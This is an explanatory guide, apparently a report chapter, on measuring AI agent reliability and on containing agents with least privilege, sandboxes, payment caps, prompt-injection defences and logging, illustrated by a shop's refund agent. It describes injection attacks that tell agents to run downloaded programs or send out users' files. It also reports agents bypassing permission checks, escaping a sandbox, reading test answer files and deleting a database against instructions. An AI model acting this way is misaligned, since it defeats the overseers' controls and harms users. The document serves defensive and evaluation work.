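For the shop, pass^8 measures how likely an agent is to respond correctly every time when eight customers send in the same complaint about the same broken lamp. It does not measure the chance of handling eight different customers correctly in a row, which is 43% for either of the agents above, given a 90% average and requests that arrive at random.

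### The Princeton measures

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that developers should measure reliability separately from average success. They looked at how fields such as aviation and nuclear power judge reliability, found four recurring concerns, and turned these into 12 metrics, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

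| Dimension | What it measures | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether the agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at a similar cost, each time | For results: (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs of a task that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| Robustness | How well it copes with faults, changed data formats and rephrased requests | Success rate with the disturbance ÷ normal success rate, up to a maximum of 1 |
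| Predictability | Whether its stated confidence matches its results | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is confidence from 0 to 1 and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how seriously | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations) |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

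Suppose two agents each solve half of the shop's test requests. Agent A always solves the same half, so p is 1 for those requests and 0 for the others. Since (2 × 1 − 1)² and (2 × 0 − 1)² both equal 1, its outcome consistency is 1. Agent B solves each request half the time, so p is always 0.5 and its outcome consistency is 0. The shop could use agent A by having staff handle the requests it fails, but agent B might get any request wrong. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the shop has to consider outcome consistency alongside the success rate.

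With only five runs per task, the formula scores erratic agents too high. Agent B will sometimes succeed four or five times out of five by luck, and its expected score is 0.2, not 0. An earlier version had the opposite fault of giving 0 to every task with mixed results. Four readers spotted the mistake, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the latest scores.

Predictability combines calibration and discrimination, which Rabanser and colleagues also report separately. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 70% of the tasks for which it states 70% confidence. But an agent that states 70% for every task can be perfectly calibrated and still not help the shop decide which refunds to check. That requires good discrimination, which the researchers measure as the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen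 failure. Random confidence scores would give 0.5.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks and none in the rest has a safety score of 0.99, and including that number would raise the overall score of almost any agent. Even when reported separately, the safety score may not distinguish rare severe harm from more frequent minor harm. A minor violation has a severity of 0.25, so an agent that commits one in 4% of tasks and causes no other harm also scores 0.99. The shop would much prefer the second agent, so it should set a limit on severe violations directly.

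### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released over about 24 months, up to May 2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. They also used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that other researchers had checked for errors.

Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also rephrased the instructions, made some tools fail, and changed field names and date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was, and a language model looked through the record for broken rules. In late November 2026 the tracker showed these ranges across the 15 agents:

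| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 17% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Consistency in types of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Consistency in order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Consistency in cost, time and other resources | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness to faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to changed formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rephrasing | 0.76 | 0.96 |
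| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |

Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

The high scores for coping with faults are less impressive than they look. Faults struck 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the testing software retried each failed call up to three times, so only about 2% of calls would end in an error that the agent had to handle. Several models coped less well with rephrased requests than with faults, which is a bad sign for a shop whose customers will describe the same broken lamp in different ways.

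The predictability results matter most for the shop's plan, which relies on the agent to pass difficult cases to staff. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA their confidence was no better at distinguishing successes from failures. The agent with the highest success rate, 80%, had the lowest discrimination score, 0.54, which is close to guessing. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence did not help identify which results were right. So the shop should use fixed rules, such as the size of the refund, to choose which cases go to staff, and use the agent's own uncertainty only as an extra signal.

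Newer models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. But the most common violations on the airline tasks were wrong charges and refunds, which are the errors the shop most needs to avoid.

### How far reliability lags behind success

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. According to the tracker, the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were also clearly more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA, and gains on τ-bench were small. The study's newest model dates from May 2026, so the findings may have little bearing on agents built on later models.

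Success rate and reliability are more closely linked than this conclusion suggests. The six agents with the highest success rates also have the six highest reliability scores. The predictability formula explains part of this link, because an agent that claims complete certainty on every task gets a predictability score equal to its success rate. The three most successful agents completed 79% to 80% of tasks and scored 0.80 or 0.81 for predictability. They would have scored 0.83 or 0.84 if they had stated 80% confidence every time.

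Whether the difference is "small" also depends on how it is measured. The least reliable agent scores 0.31 below perfect and the most reliable 0.13 below, a reduction of more than half. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that slower progress in reliability isn't necessarily slow, and that a straight line through their data would reach 100% in three years. They don't expect progress to follow that line, because they think the step from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

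A reviewer on PREreview, a site for reviews of research papers, praised the study but questioned several choices. The reviewer argued that equal weights make little sense for a financial firm, which would care far more about broken rules than about variable computing costs. The review also noted that agents' reports of their own confidence may depend on how the tester words the question. It added that nobody has established how well the AI judge rates harm, and asked whether some metrics overlap and so count the same strength twice.

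Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They add that they used only one kind of scaffolding for each collection of tasks and reduced the models' randomness where possible, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. They argue that being good at a task makes a model reliable only when its accuracy is nearly perfect. They also agree that consistency is sometimes a fault, for example in a brainstorming tool, and that users should drop the metrics that don't suit their purpose. An agent that handles refunds should be consistent, since two customers with the same complaint should get the same answer.

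These measurements are worth making whether or not reliability lags. Rabanser and colleagues argue that their metrics could have given warning of known failures, such as when an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database against instructions. Although that is easy to claim in hindsight, a team that had only an average success rate would have had no warning.

### How many clean runs a claim needs

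A deployer may not care much about a wrongly worded email but want near certainty that the agent won't pay the wrong person. Suppose that it tests the agent n times and never sees that happen. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean record still leaves plausible:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

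After 300 clean runs, the shop can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean runs, and at 10,000 requests a day that rate would still allow one wrong payment a day. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives exact upper limits on the failure rate for smaller tests, which are 13.9% after 20 clean runs and 5.8% after 50.

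A single failure makes the test much longer. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing with 90% confidence that an agent fails less than 5% of the time takes 45 runs if there are no failures, 77 if there is one and 105 if there are two. By similar reasoning, one wrong payment would raise the number of runs the shop needs from 30,000 to about 47,000.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand copies of the broken-lamp request would show only that the agent can handle broken lamps. Running the 26 airline tasks five times each gives 130 runs, but a tester learns much less from them than from 130 different tasks. *Physical AI* warns that these limits do not apply when conditions change. A refund agent tested in October, for example, will get very different requests after Christmas.

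A reported failure rate of 0% means little without these details. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared zero and near-zero results from several AI developers and found that the developers had counted different things. OpenAI's result concerned repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. When a supplier advertises an agent with no recorded failures, the shop should ask how many runs there were, how the supplier chose them, and what counted as a failure.

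Small samples are especially risky when a deployer uses them to grant more autonomy. After ten approved refunds in a row, an agent's failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 25.9%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that an agent needs 59 clean approvals in a row to support a 5% limit on failures. If the count restarts after each failure, an agent that fails exactly 5% of the time will eventually achieve that streak, after 392 approvals on average. A deployer that keeps restarting the count will therefore grant more autonomy to agents that don't meet its standard. It would do better to count all failures over a fixed number of requests.

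Princeton's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to the US government, suggests that autonomous agents in critical infrastructure will need between 99.9% and 99.999% reliability. At the shop's volume, that range runs from ten failures a day to one every ten days. Proving 99.999% reliability through testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. The shop can reduce the testing it needs by setting a firm limit on payments, because it then loses less money per failure and can accept a higher failure rate.

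### Choosing the tests and the testers

Mistakes in the tests can make such precision meaningless. If one task in a hundred has a wrong answer key, no honest agent can score above 99%. In τ-bench, researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, success rates rose significantly and the agents' confidence matched their results better. Some agents had looked overconfident because their correct answers were marked wrong.

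Tests can also be too easy to cheat. The Princeton team found that agents taking the GAIA test could open a folder that held the correct answers, and that some went straight to websites with copies of the answers. File names also showed which test it was. Princeton has since closed these routes. Hiding the name of a test may not be enough, because models increasingly recognise tests without it.

The shop needs its own tests because no public test set covers its returns policy. It could take several hundred old requests, remove the customers' names, and run the agent on them in a sandbox with copies of the order database and the payment tool. The sample should include rare and awkward cases, and in some cases the shop should reword the message, delay the database's responses or rename a field. The shop should also test the agent with hostile messages and, if it will deal with other agents,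 in conversations with them.

Grading is easiest when the shop can compare the final state of the database with the correct one, as τ-bench does. This is quick and objective, but Yao and colleagues point out that it misses some violations. For example, an agent can record the right return without asking the customer to confirm it, and the database will still match. Catching this requires reading the record of the agent's steps. A language model can read thousands of these records, and staff can then check a random sample of its verdicts and every case it marks as serious.

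Outside evaluators bring experience and have less reason to overstate the agent's reliability. METR runs each task six times and uses both software and people to look for runs where the agent exploited a flaw in the test instead of doing the work. Several people then review the suspicious runs. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR says it cannot cover every important model. METR also does not publish the length of task that agents complete 99% of the time, because that would require many more tasks and the result would be very sensitive to broken ones. A small shop is unlikely to get this much attention, but it could ask the company that sells the agent for an independent test of the product, then focus its own effort on the parts specific to the shop.

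### Releasing in stages and testing again

In its submission, Princeton recommends that deployers set minimum scores for reliability before an agent moves from a sandbox to real work. The scores should be higher for a customer service agent that handles money than for an internal research assistant. The submission doesn't say what the scores should be, and it is hard to see how one number could suit every deployer. The shop could work backwards from the harm it can tolerate, and collect more evidence at each stage before it gives the agent more power:

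| Stage | What the agent does | Requests | Serious failure rate that a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Settles old requests with copies of the tools | 300 | Above 1% |
| Trial alongside staff | Proposes decisions on new requests, while staff decide separately | 3,000 | Above 0.1% |
| Limited release | Pays refunds of up to £20 by itself | 30,000 | Above 0.01% |

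The trial alongside staff only works if staff decide without seeing the agent's proposal. Otherwise they may follow its mistakes, or correct them before anyone counts them, and in both cases the agent's record will look better than it should. When the agent and staff disagree, a manager has to find out which was right, since staff make mistakes too. The limited release would take a month if the shop sent the agent 1,000 requests a day. It has to involve real customers because no sandbox can reproduce everything they write. They bear some risk during that month, but the £20 limit keeps the cost of each error low.

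Much of this evidence may not hold for a new version of the model. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models were not always more reliable, and even a small change to the agent's instructions can alter its behaviour. The shop should therefore rerun its tests whenever the model, the instructions or a tool changes, and also at regular intervals, because its customers and products change too.

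Small tests will miss most changes for the worse. According to *Physical AI*, the difference between 60% and 70% success over 20 trials may be due to chance. The shop would need about 2,300 separate requests for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that the failure rate has doubled from 1% to 2%. Giving both versions the same requests makes the comparison more precise, because neither version gets harder requests than the other.

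Few shops will repeat a month-long release every time a supplier updates a model. They could instead keep the old version available, run the sandbox tests on the new one, and then send it a small share of requests under the £20 limit, raising the limit as the new version builds up its own record. This works only if the supplier announces updates in advance and lets customers stay on the old version for a while, so the shop should ask for both in the contract.

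## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

A shop's refund agent might pass every stage of testing and still make one wrong payment a day, and customers who try to cheat it will not behave like the customers in the tests. The shop therefore needs limits that hold even when the agent is wrong or an attacker is steering it. The usual starting point is least privilege, the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task requires.

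### Tools and access

The shop should begin by listing what a refund requires. The agent has to look up an order, see the delivery date, open a photograph, check earlier claims, issue a refund, email the customer and pass a case to staff. It never has to change prices or delete accounts, so the scaffolding shouldn't offer it tools for either. A narrow tool that takes an order number and returns that order is also safer than one that runs any query on the order database, which can return every customer's address. However, narrow tools take longer to build, and staff have to handle any case that needs something not on the list.

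Limiting an agent to the tools its task needs can block many attacks. *AgentArmor* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the technology company ByteDance, compares defences on AgentDojo, a test in which agents do simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while reading content that may hide an attacker's instructions. Without a defence, 41% of the attacks succeeded. When a language model chose the tools for each task in advance and removed the rest, 6% succeeded. This defence could not stop attacks that misused a tool the task did need.

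Access can also be limited to a single case. When a customer writes about a lamp, the scaffolding can give the agent access to that customer's record and that order, usually through short-lived credentials, and withdraw it when the case closes. An attacker who takes over the agent during one case then can't browse other customers' records. Progent, a system that writes an access policy for each task and updates it as results come in, cut successful attacks to 2% in the ByteDance tests. But the agent completed only 64% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 73% without a defence. In the shop, per-case access would cause similar problems when a customer replies after a week or asks about two orders at once.

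The agent's memory should also expire. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent reads during a search can corrupt its long-term memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later. If the refund agent starts each case with an empty memory, one customer cannot plant content there that affects the next customer's case. However, the agent also won't remember useful information, such as that a courier lost three parcels in the same street last week.

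All these limits have to be enforced outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, reports that the company found Mythos 5.1 working around broken permission checks during monitoring. In very rare cases it started further agents with permission checks switched off. Such behaviour appeared in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and it served the user's task rather than some other goal. But an agent that makes 400,000 tool calls a day has many chances to show rare behaviour. The payment software should therefore enforce the refund agent's £50 limit, because the agent can break a limit that exists only in its instructions.

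### Files and network

A sandbox has to isolate both files and the network. If the shop restricts only files, limiting the agent to the folder for the current case, the agent can still send anyone the customer's name, address and photographs from that folder. If the shop restricts only the network, the agent can't contact a stranger directly, but it can change files that other programs rely on, such as the settings that block the network or a script that runs every night on a machine with internet access.

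*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attacks that use hidden instructions to hijack an agent. In one, the instructions told the agent to download a program from an unknown address and run it. In another, they told it to send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. In tests by CAISI's staff, the agent frequently obeyed.

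The strictest network rule blocks everything except named destinations. For the refund agent, these might be the order database, the payment company, the courier and the email service. A list of forbidden addresses is much weaker, because an attacker can register a new address in minutes. The rule has to cover reading web pages as well as sending data, because a request for a page can carry private data out in the web address. Permitted services need limits too. An email service delivers to anyone, so the shop should fix the recipient to the email address on the order.

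Even a careful list of permitted addresses can leave gaps. Wang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal data by sending the user an email, even if the user never clicked on it. The attacker got the data out partly through loopholes in the rules on which addresses a page may contact.

Restricting the refund agent to named destinations has almost no effect on its work, because it deals with the same few services every day. The same restriction would make a research agent lose most of its value, and a coding agent would often fail because it couldn't get a software library it needed. The deployer of a coding agent can keep approved libraries on its own server. For research, a deployer can let one agent browse freely without access to private data and give the private data to a second agent that has no browser.

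Sandboxes also have flaws. Anthropic reports that, during external testing, Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, which the company rated a low-severity incident. OpenAI's agents got past network restrictions in the summer of 2026. The shop should therefore run the agent on a machine that holds nothing else worth stealing, so that an escape would do little harm.

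### Caps on amounts and rates

Suppose the shop lets the agent pay refunds of up to £50 without approval, and at most 500 of them an hour. Suppose also that staff need two hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. Then

greatest loss = £50 × 500 per hour × 2 hours = £50,000

This bound holds whatever goes wrong inside the model, whether it misreads the returns policy, gets a bad update or follows a thief's instructions. The actual loss would usually be much smaller, but the shop now knows the most it could lose to a fault it catches within two hours, and can decide whether it could afford that loss.

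Halving any of the three numbers halves the bound, but the drawbacks differ. Suppose the agent pays 6,000 refunds on an ordinary day, 450 of them in the busiest hour, and 1,500 of the 6,000 are between £25 and £50.

| Change | New bound | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of £25 instead of £50 | £25,000 | Staff decide 1,500 more refunds a day, about 12.5 hours of work at 30 seconds each |
| 250 refunds an hour instead of 500 | £25,000 | Refunds queue all day, and the agent barely clears them overnight |
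| One hour to detect a fault instead of two | £25,000 | The shop sets up an alarm, and staff answer the false ones |

Shortening the detection time is the least disruptive change, because honest customers don't notice it. An alarm that compares refunds in each 15-minute period with the usual amount might cut detection time to 15 minutes and the bound to £6,250.

The two-hour detection time is also the least certain of the three numbers. It is a guess about how quickly people will notice a fault, whereas software enforces the cap and the rate exactly. If a fault ran at the full rate for a whole day before anyone noticed, the loss could reach £600,000. A thief who took one £50 refund an hour would probably not set off an alarm and would collect £36,000 in a month.

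Two further caps would deal with much of this with few drawbacks. If the average refund is £18, refunds in the busiest hour total about £8,100, so a ceiling of £10,000 an hour on total payments would delay few honest refunds. It would lower the two-hour bound from £50,000 to £20,000. A limit per customer and per card would stop a thief who steals slowly, unless the thief had many accounts. The payment software can also require that refunds go to the card used for the purchase and never exceed the price of the goods.

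If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and each keeps its own count, the true bound is ten times the calculated one. The calculation also covers only refunds. If the agent can issue vouchers, those need a cap too, and a cap on money does not limit the harm from emailing customers' addresses to a stranger.

### Actions that staff can undo

The shop could hold each refund for two hours before sending the money. If staff noticed a fault within that time, they could cancel all the payments it had caused, and the shop would lose almost nothing. Customers would wait two hours longer for a refund that often takes days to reach a card.

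Other actions also have alternatives that are easier to reverse. The agent can archive a record instead of deleting it, or offer store credit instead of cash to a customer who is equally happy with either. These choices use storage and add delay, but they make rollback possible, which means restoring a system to its state before the agent acted. Rollback can't retrieve private information that has already reached a stranger, so the shop should be strictest about access to personal data, even if the agent only reads it.

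### Why prompt injection persists

The limits described so far apply to both mistakes and attacks. Prompt injection makes them more urgent because it lets an attacker choose how the agent uses its permissions.

The attack persists because the shop's instructions and the customer's words reach the model in one stream of text, and the model has to work out which parts are commands. CAISI regards this as the latest form of an old problem in computer security. Programmers largely solved it for databases by sending the command and the data separately, so that a surname that looks like a command is still treated as a surname. Language models have no separation as firm as this. Developers mark where the operator's instructions begin and train models to respect the markers, but an attacker can write text that resembles a marker.

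The shop can't tell its agent to ignore customers' requests, because a message such as "Please refund my other card" is both information about what the customer wants and an instruction to the agent. The model has to judge which requests to act on, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings until one works.

### How often attacks succeed

The largest public test took place in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 leading models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the contest, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies sponsored it. The organisers wrote 44 simulated jobs, each with tools, rules and a harmful act that contestants tried to make the agent carry out, such as revealing another patient's medical records. Contestants could ask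 the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. Automated judges scored the results, and experts from government institutes were available to hear appeals.

The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times, including repeatedly against every model. Some of the most common attacks imitated the markers around the operator's instructions. Hidden instructions succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, the category closest to a fraudulent refund, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The organisers later ran 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. Most agents broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries, and the more capable models were not consistently safer.

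CAISI's smaller evaluation shows how much attack success rates depend on who writes the attacks. Its staff tested an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had done well against AgentDojo's standard attacks. The strongest succeeded 11% of the time. The staff then worked with the UK institute to write attacks for this model and tried them on tasks they had set aside. The success rate rose to 81%, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other settings.

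CAISI also tested repeated attacks. Across five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% after one try to 80% after 25. If every task had been equally vulnerable, 25 tries would almost never have failed, so at least one task must have been much harder to attack than the others. An average can therefore overstate or understate the risk a deployer faces. The shop needs to know how often an attacker can trigger a payment, even if most attacks in a test only produce a silly email.

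A later contest allowed only hidden instructions and usually required the agent's final reply to show no sign of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose in step with attempts throughout the contest, so the contestants were not running out of ideas. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones.

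About 3.2% of attempts succeeded in this contest and 3.4% in the 2025 one, but the models, tasks and rules differed too much to establish a trend. Dziemian and colleagues call their figures an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because contestants saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A thief writing to the shop would know much less but could send more than one message, and the contest did not test attacks that build up over several messages.

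By September 2026 the best measured attack success rates were much lower. Anthropic's system card gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, chosen because they had worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, 0.1% of attacks succeeded on one try and 1.0% within 15 tries. The 15-try rate was 9.2% for the strongest model from another company and between 24% and 53% for most others. Gray Swan ran the tests, which makes the figures more credible than a company's own measurements. But a safety filter had passed 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model, so the score reflects the product rather than the new model alone.

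These attacks were also fixed in advance, like the ones that had made Claude 3.5 Sonnet look safe, with an attack success rate of 11%. Anthropic itself warns that fixed sets of attacks can give a false sense of security. For example, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 tries for Anthropic's Opus 5, but the September card, which adds nine scenarios and 670 attacks, reports 4.8% for the same model.

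How an agent interacts with software also affects how often attacks succeed. Within 15 tries, attackers beat Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer through the screen, 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used defined tools. VentureBeat reported a larger gap for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, which withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it controlled a screen without extra safeguards, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. The tasks differed too, but these results are another reason for the shop to build narrow tools instead of letting its agent click through the staff software.

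Other companies' models seem to have a similar weakness. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed under direct attack but failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content.

The shop should also limit repeated tries, because they make an attack much more likely to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first try, 33.6% within ten tries and 63% within 100. The shop could send a customer's case to staff after two or three suspicious messages, though this might annoy an honest customer who writes oddly.

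Gray Swan has continued to run the contest, most recently in August 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI company Reflection also describes a new public bounty for attacks on agent products in actual use. Deployers should learn more from the bounty's results than from tests of models in simulated jobs, because the targets include the scaffolding around the model.

### Training, filters and separation

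Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, sort defences by where they act. Developers can train the model to resist injected instructions, screen or rewrite what the model reads, or build the surrounding system so that untrusted text can't choose the agent's actions. The ByteDance team tested examples of each on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
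|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 73% |
| SecAlign: trains the model to prefer legitimate instructions | 2% | 76% |
| Progent: writes an access policy for each task | 2% | 64% |
| AgentArmor: traces what led to each action | 3% | 72% |
| CaMeL: plans before reading untrusted text | 0% | 48% |

On these figures, training looks like the best choice against AgentDojo's standard attacks, since SecAlign blocked nearly all of them without reducing usefulness. But in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues, people broke a SecAlign model, along with all the others. The shop can choose a model that resists well, but usually only the model developer can improve that resistance through training.

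Filters are easier to add, but a poor one can do more harm than good. One detector in the ByteDance comparison stopped the agent whenever a tool's result looked suspicious, and it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only 43% of its ordinary tasks. Simpler measures did little to stop attacks. Marking outside text and telling the agent to ignore instructions in it left 23% of attacks successful, and repeating the user's request after each tool call left 28%. For the screen-control attacks on Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, which is still too high to deter a determined attacker.

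In Claude Code, Anthropic now pairs auto mode's reviewing model with a filter that inspects tool outputs before the agent acts on them. An attack has to get past both, and the pairing helps most if the two have different weaknesses.

CaMeL takes a different approach, with two models and a program between them. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how the software labels each value with its source and with who may read it. In the shop it might work like this:

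1. A planning model sees the shop's instructions but not the customer's message. It writes a short program that looks up the order, asks whether the goods are faulty and, if they are, refunds the price.
2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the message and the photograph and answers the program's question.
3. The software runs the program and keeps track of where every value came from.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks those labels against the shop's rules. The amount must come from the order database, for example, and never from the customer's message.

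A hidden instruction could still make the reading model label an undamaged lamp as faulty. The shop would then lose the price of a lamp, as it would if a customer lied. The instruction could not add a payment, raise the amount or send anyone's address elsewhere.

Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's performance. The table shows a loss of 25 percentage points in completed tasks, and CaMeL took about 47 seconds on average, more than twice as long as AgentArmor. Those figures come from the developers of a rival system, who used models from 2024 and early 2025. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) instead describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of undefended agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that an extended version lost less usefulness with stronger models, so the penalty may well be smaller now. Refunds also suit the design better than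 most work, since nearly every case follows the same plan. By contrast, an assistant told to "do whatever this email asks" can't plan before it reads the email.

CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when one protected agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database, and a coordinating agent asked a third to send a colleague a summary, which contained a hidden instruction. The coordinating agent had treated the summary as untrusted data, but the third agent received it as part of its instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with a revised version that also kept instructions and data separate between agents.

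AgentArmor lets the agent plan freely. Before each tool call, it builds a graph of which earlier inputs influenced the proposed action, adds information about the tools and data, and checks the result against security rules. If an amount in a customer's message led the refund agent to attempt a second payment, the graph should show the link. AgentArmor reduces usefulness by only one percentage point when there is no attack.

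AgentArmor relies on a language model to draw much of the graph, and an attacker can exploit the model's mistakes. It blocked only 40% of the successful attacks in one category, where the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions and the document contained the attack. It defends by stopping the whole task. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of tasks completed fell from 72% without an attack to 48% during attacks. The shop could tolerate this, because staff could take over the cases AgentArmor stopped.

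### Do limits matter more than detection?

Security advice often puts limits on access ahead of attempts to recognise attacks. In an ordinary week, neither is clearly more important, because the average loss depends on the number of successful attacks multiplied by the amount each can take. Suppose a shop's agent receives 100 messages a day that contain hidden instructions. If it falls for 5% of them but can pay only £50 at a time, the shop loses an average of £250 a day. If it falls for only 0.1% but can pay £5,000 at a time, the average loss is £500 a day. With the 0.1% rate and the £50 cap, it is £5 a day.

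The difference appears when attackers improve. If all 100 messages succeeded, the £50 cap would limit the loss to £5,000 a day, however the messages were worded, while the other agent could lose £500,000. CAISI's team raised one model's failure rate from 11% to 81% by writing better attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have bypassed defences that had reported no successful attacks.

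Limits protect much less against harm an agent can do within its permissions. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose actions close to each agent's normal work. In one scenario, an assistant that was checking for urgent emails marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. A list of permitted tools would not have prevented this, since such an assistant may well need to mark messages as read. The refund agent could also refuse valid claims without exceeding any limit, and the shop would find out only by checking the results.

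So the advice is right about the worst case, and the shop should set its caps before it buys a detector. But the shop can't use caps to identify which of 6,000 small refunds were fraudulent.

### Tools from other companies

The shop will probably not write every tool itself. Many agents connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets a supplier publish tools for any compatible agent. The agent reads each tool's description to learn how to use it. Chu warns that a malicious supplier can hide instructions in the description to steal data, and that the agent can't distinguish such a supplier from a legitimate one. The hidden instructions are in place before any customer writes to the shop.

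The designs that handle customers' messages well offer little protection here. Peters-Gill and colleagues' account of CaMeL treats tool descriptions as trusted, so the planning model would read the hidden instruction. AgentArmor's developers assume that tools behave as specified and do not address tools that misreport their results.

Chu generalises the point into a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another. This is close to true by definition, and many real attacks cross layers, but a deployer could easily overlook the limitation. For example, a filter on customers' messages cannot detect an attack hidden in a tool description, however good the filter is.

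Suppose the shop wants to use a courier's tracking tool. Staff should read the tool's description before connecting it and lock the version, so that the supplier can't change the description later without another review. The tool should run in its own sandbox, receive only a tracking number and contact only the courier. The tool's replies still go to the agent, so the shop should treat them as untrusted, like a customer's message.

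Pinning a tool to one version also delays security fixes, and each review takes time that a small shop may not have. A shop that uses only a few services may find it cheaper to write the connections in-house. One that wants dozens of outside tools should either expect to pay someone to keep checking them or give the agent that uses them no access to payments.

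## Recording, monitoring and stopping an agent at work

The shop calculated that a fault in its refund agent could cost at most £50,000, as long as staff noticed the fault and stopped the agent within two hours. The payment software enforces the limits on amounts and rates, but the two-hour limit depends on staff. To meet it, the shop has to record what the agent does, watch for signs of trouble and have a stop control that works.

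### What to record

Casper and Mindermann want agent logs to cover inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected. The entry for one step of a lamp case might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case, step and time | Case 8841, step 31, 14:02:07 |
| Versions | Which model, instructions and payment tool were in use |
| New input | The order record and the customer's photograph |
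| Tool call and parameters | Issue refund, £32, card used for the purchase |
| Result | The payment company's receipt number |
| Stated reason | "Base is cracked, and delivery was 12 days ago" |
| Authority | Under the £50 limit, so no staff approval |

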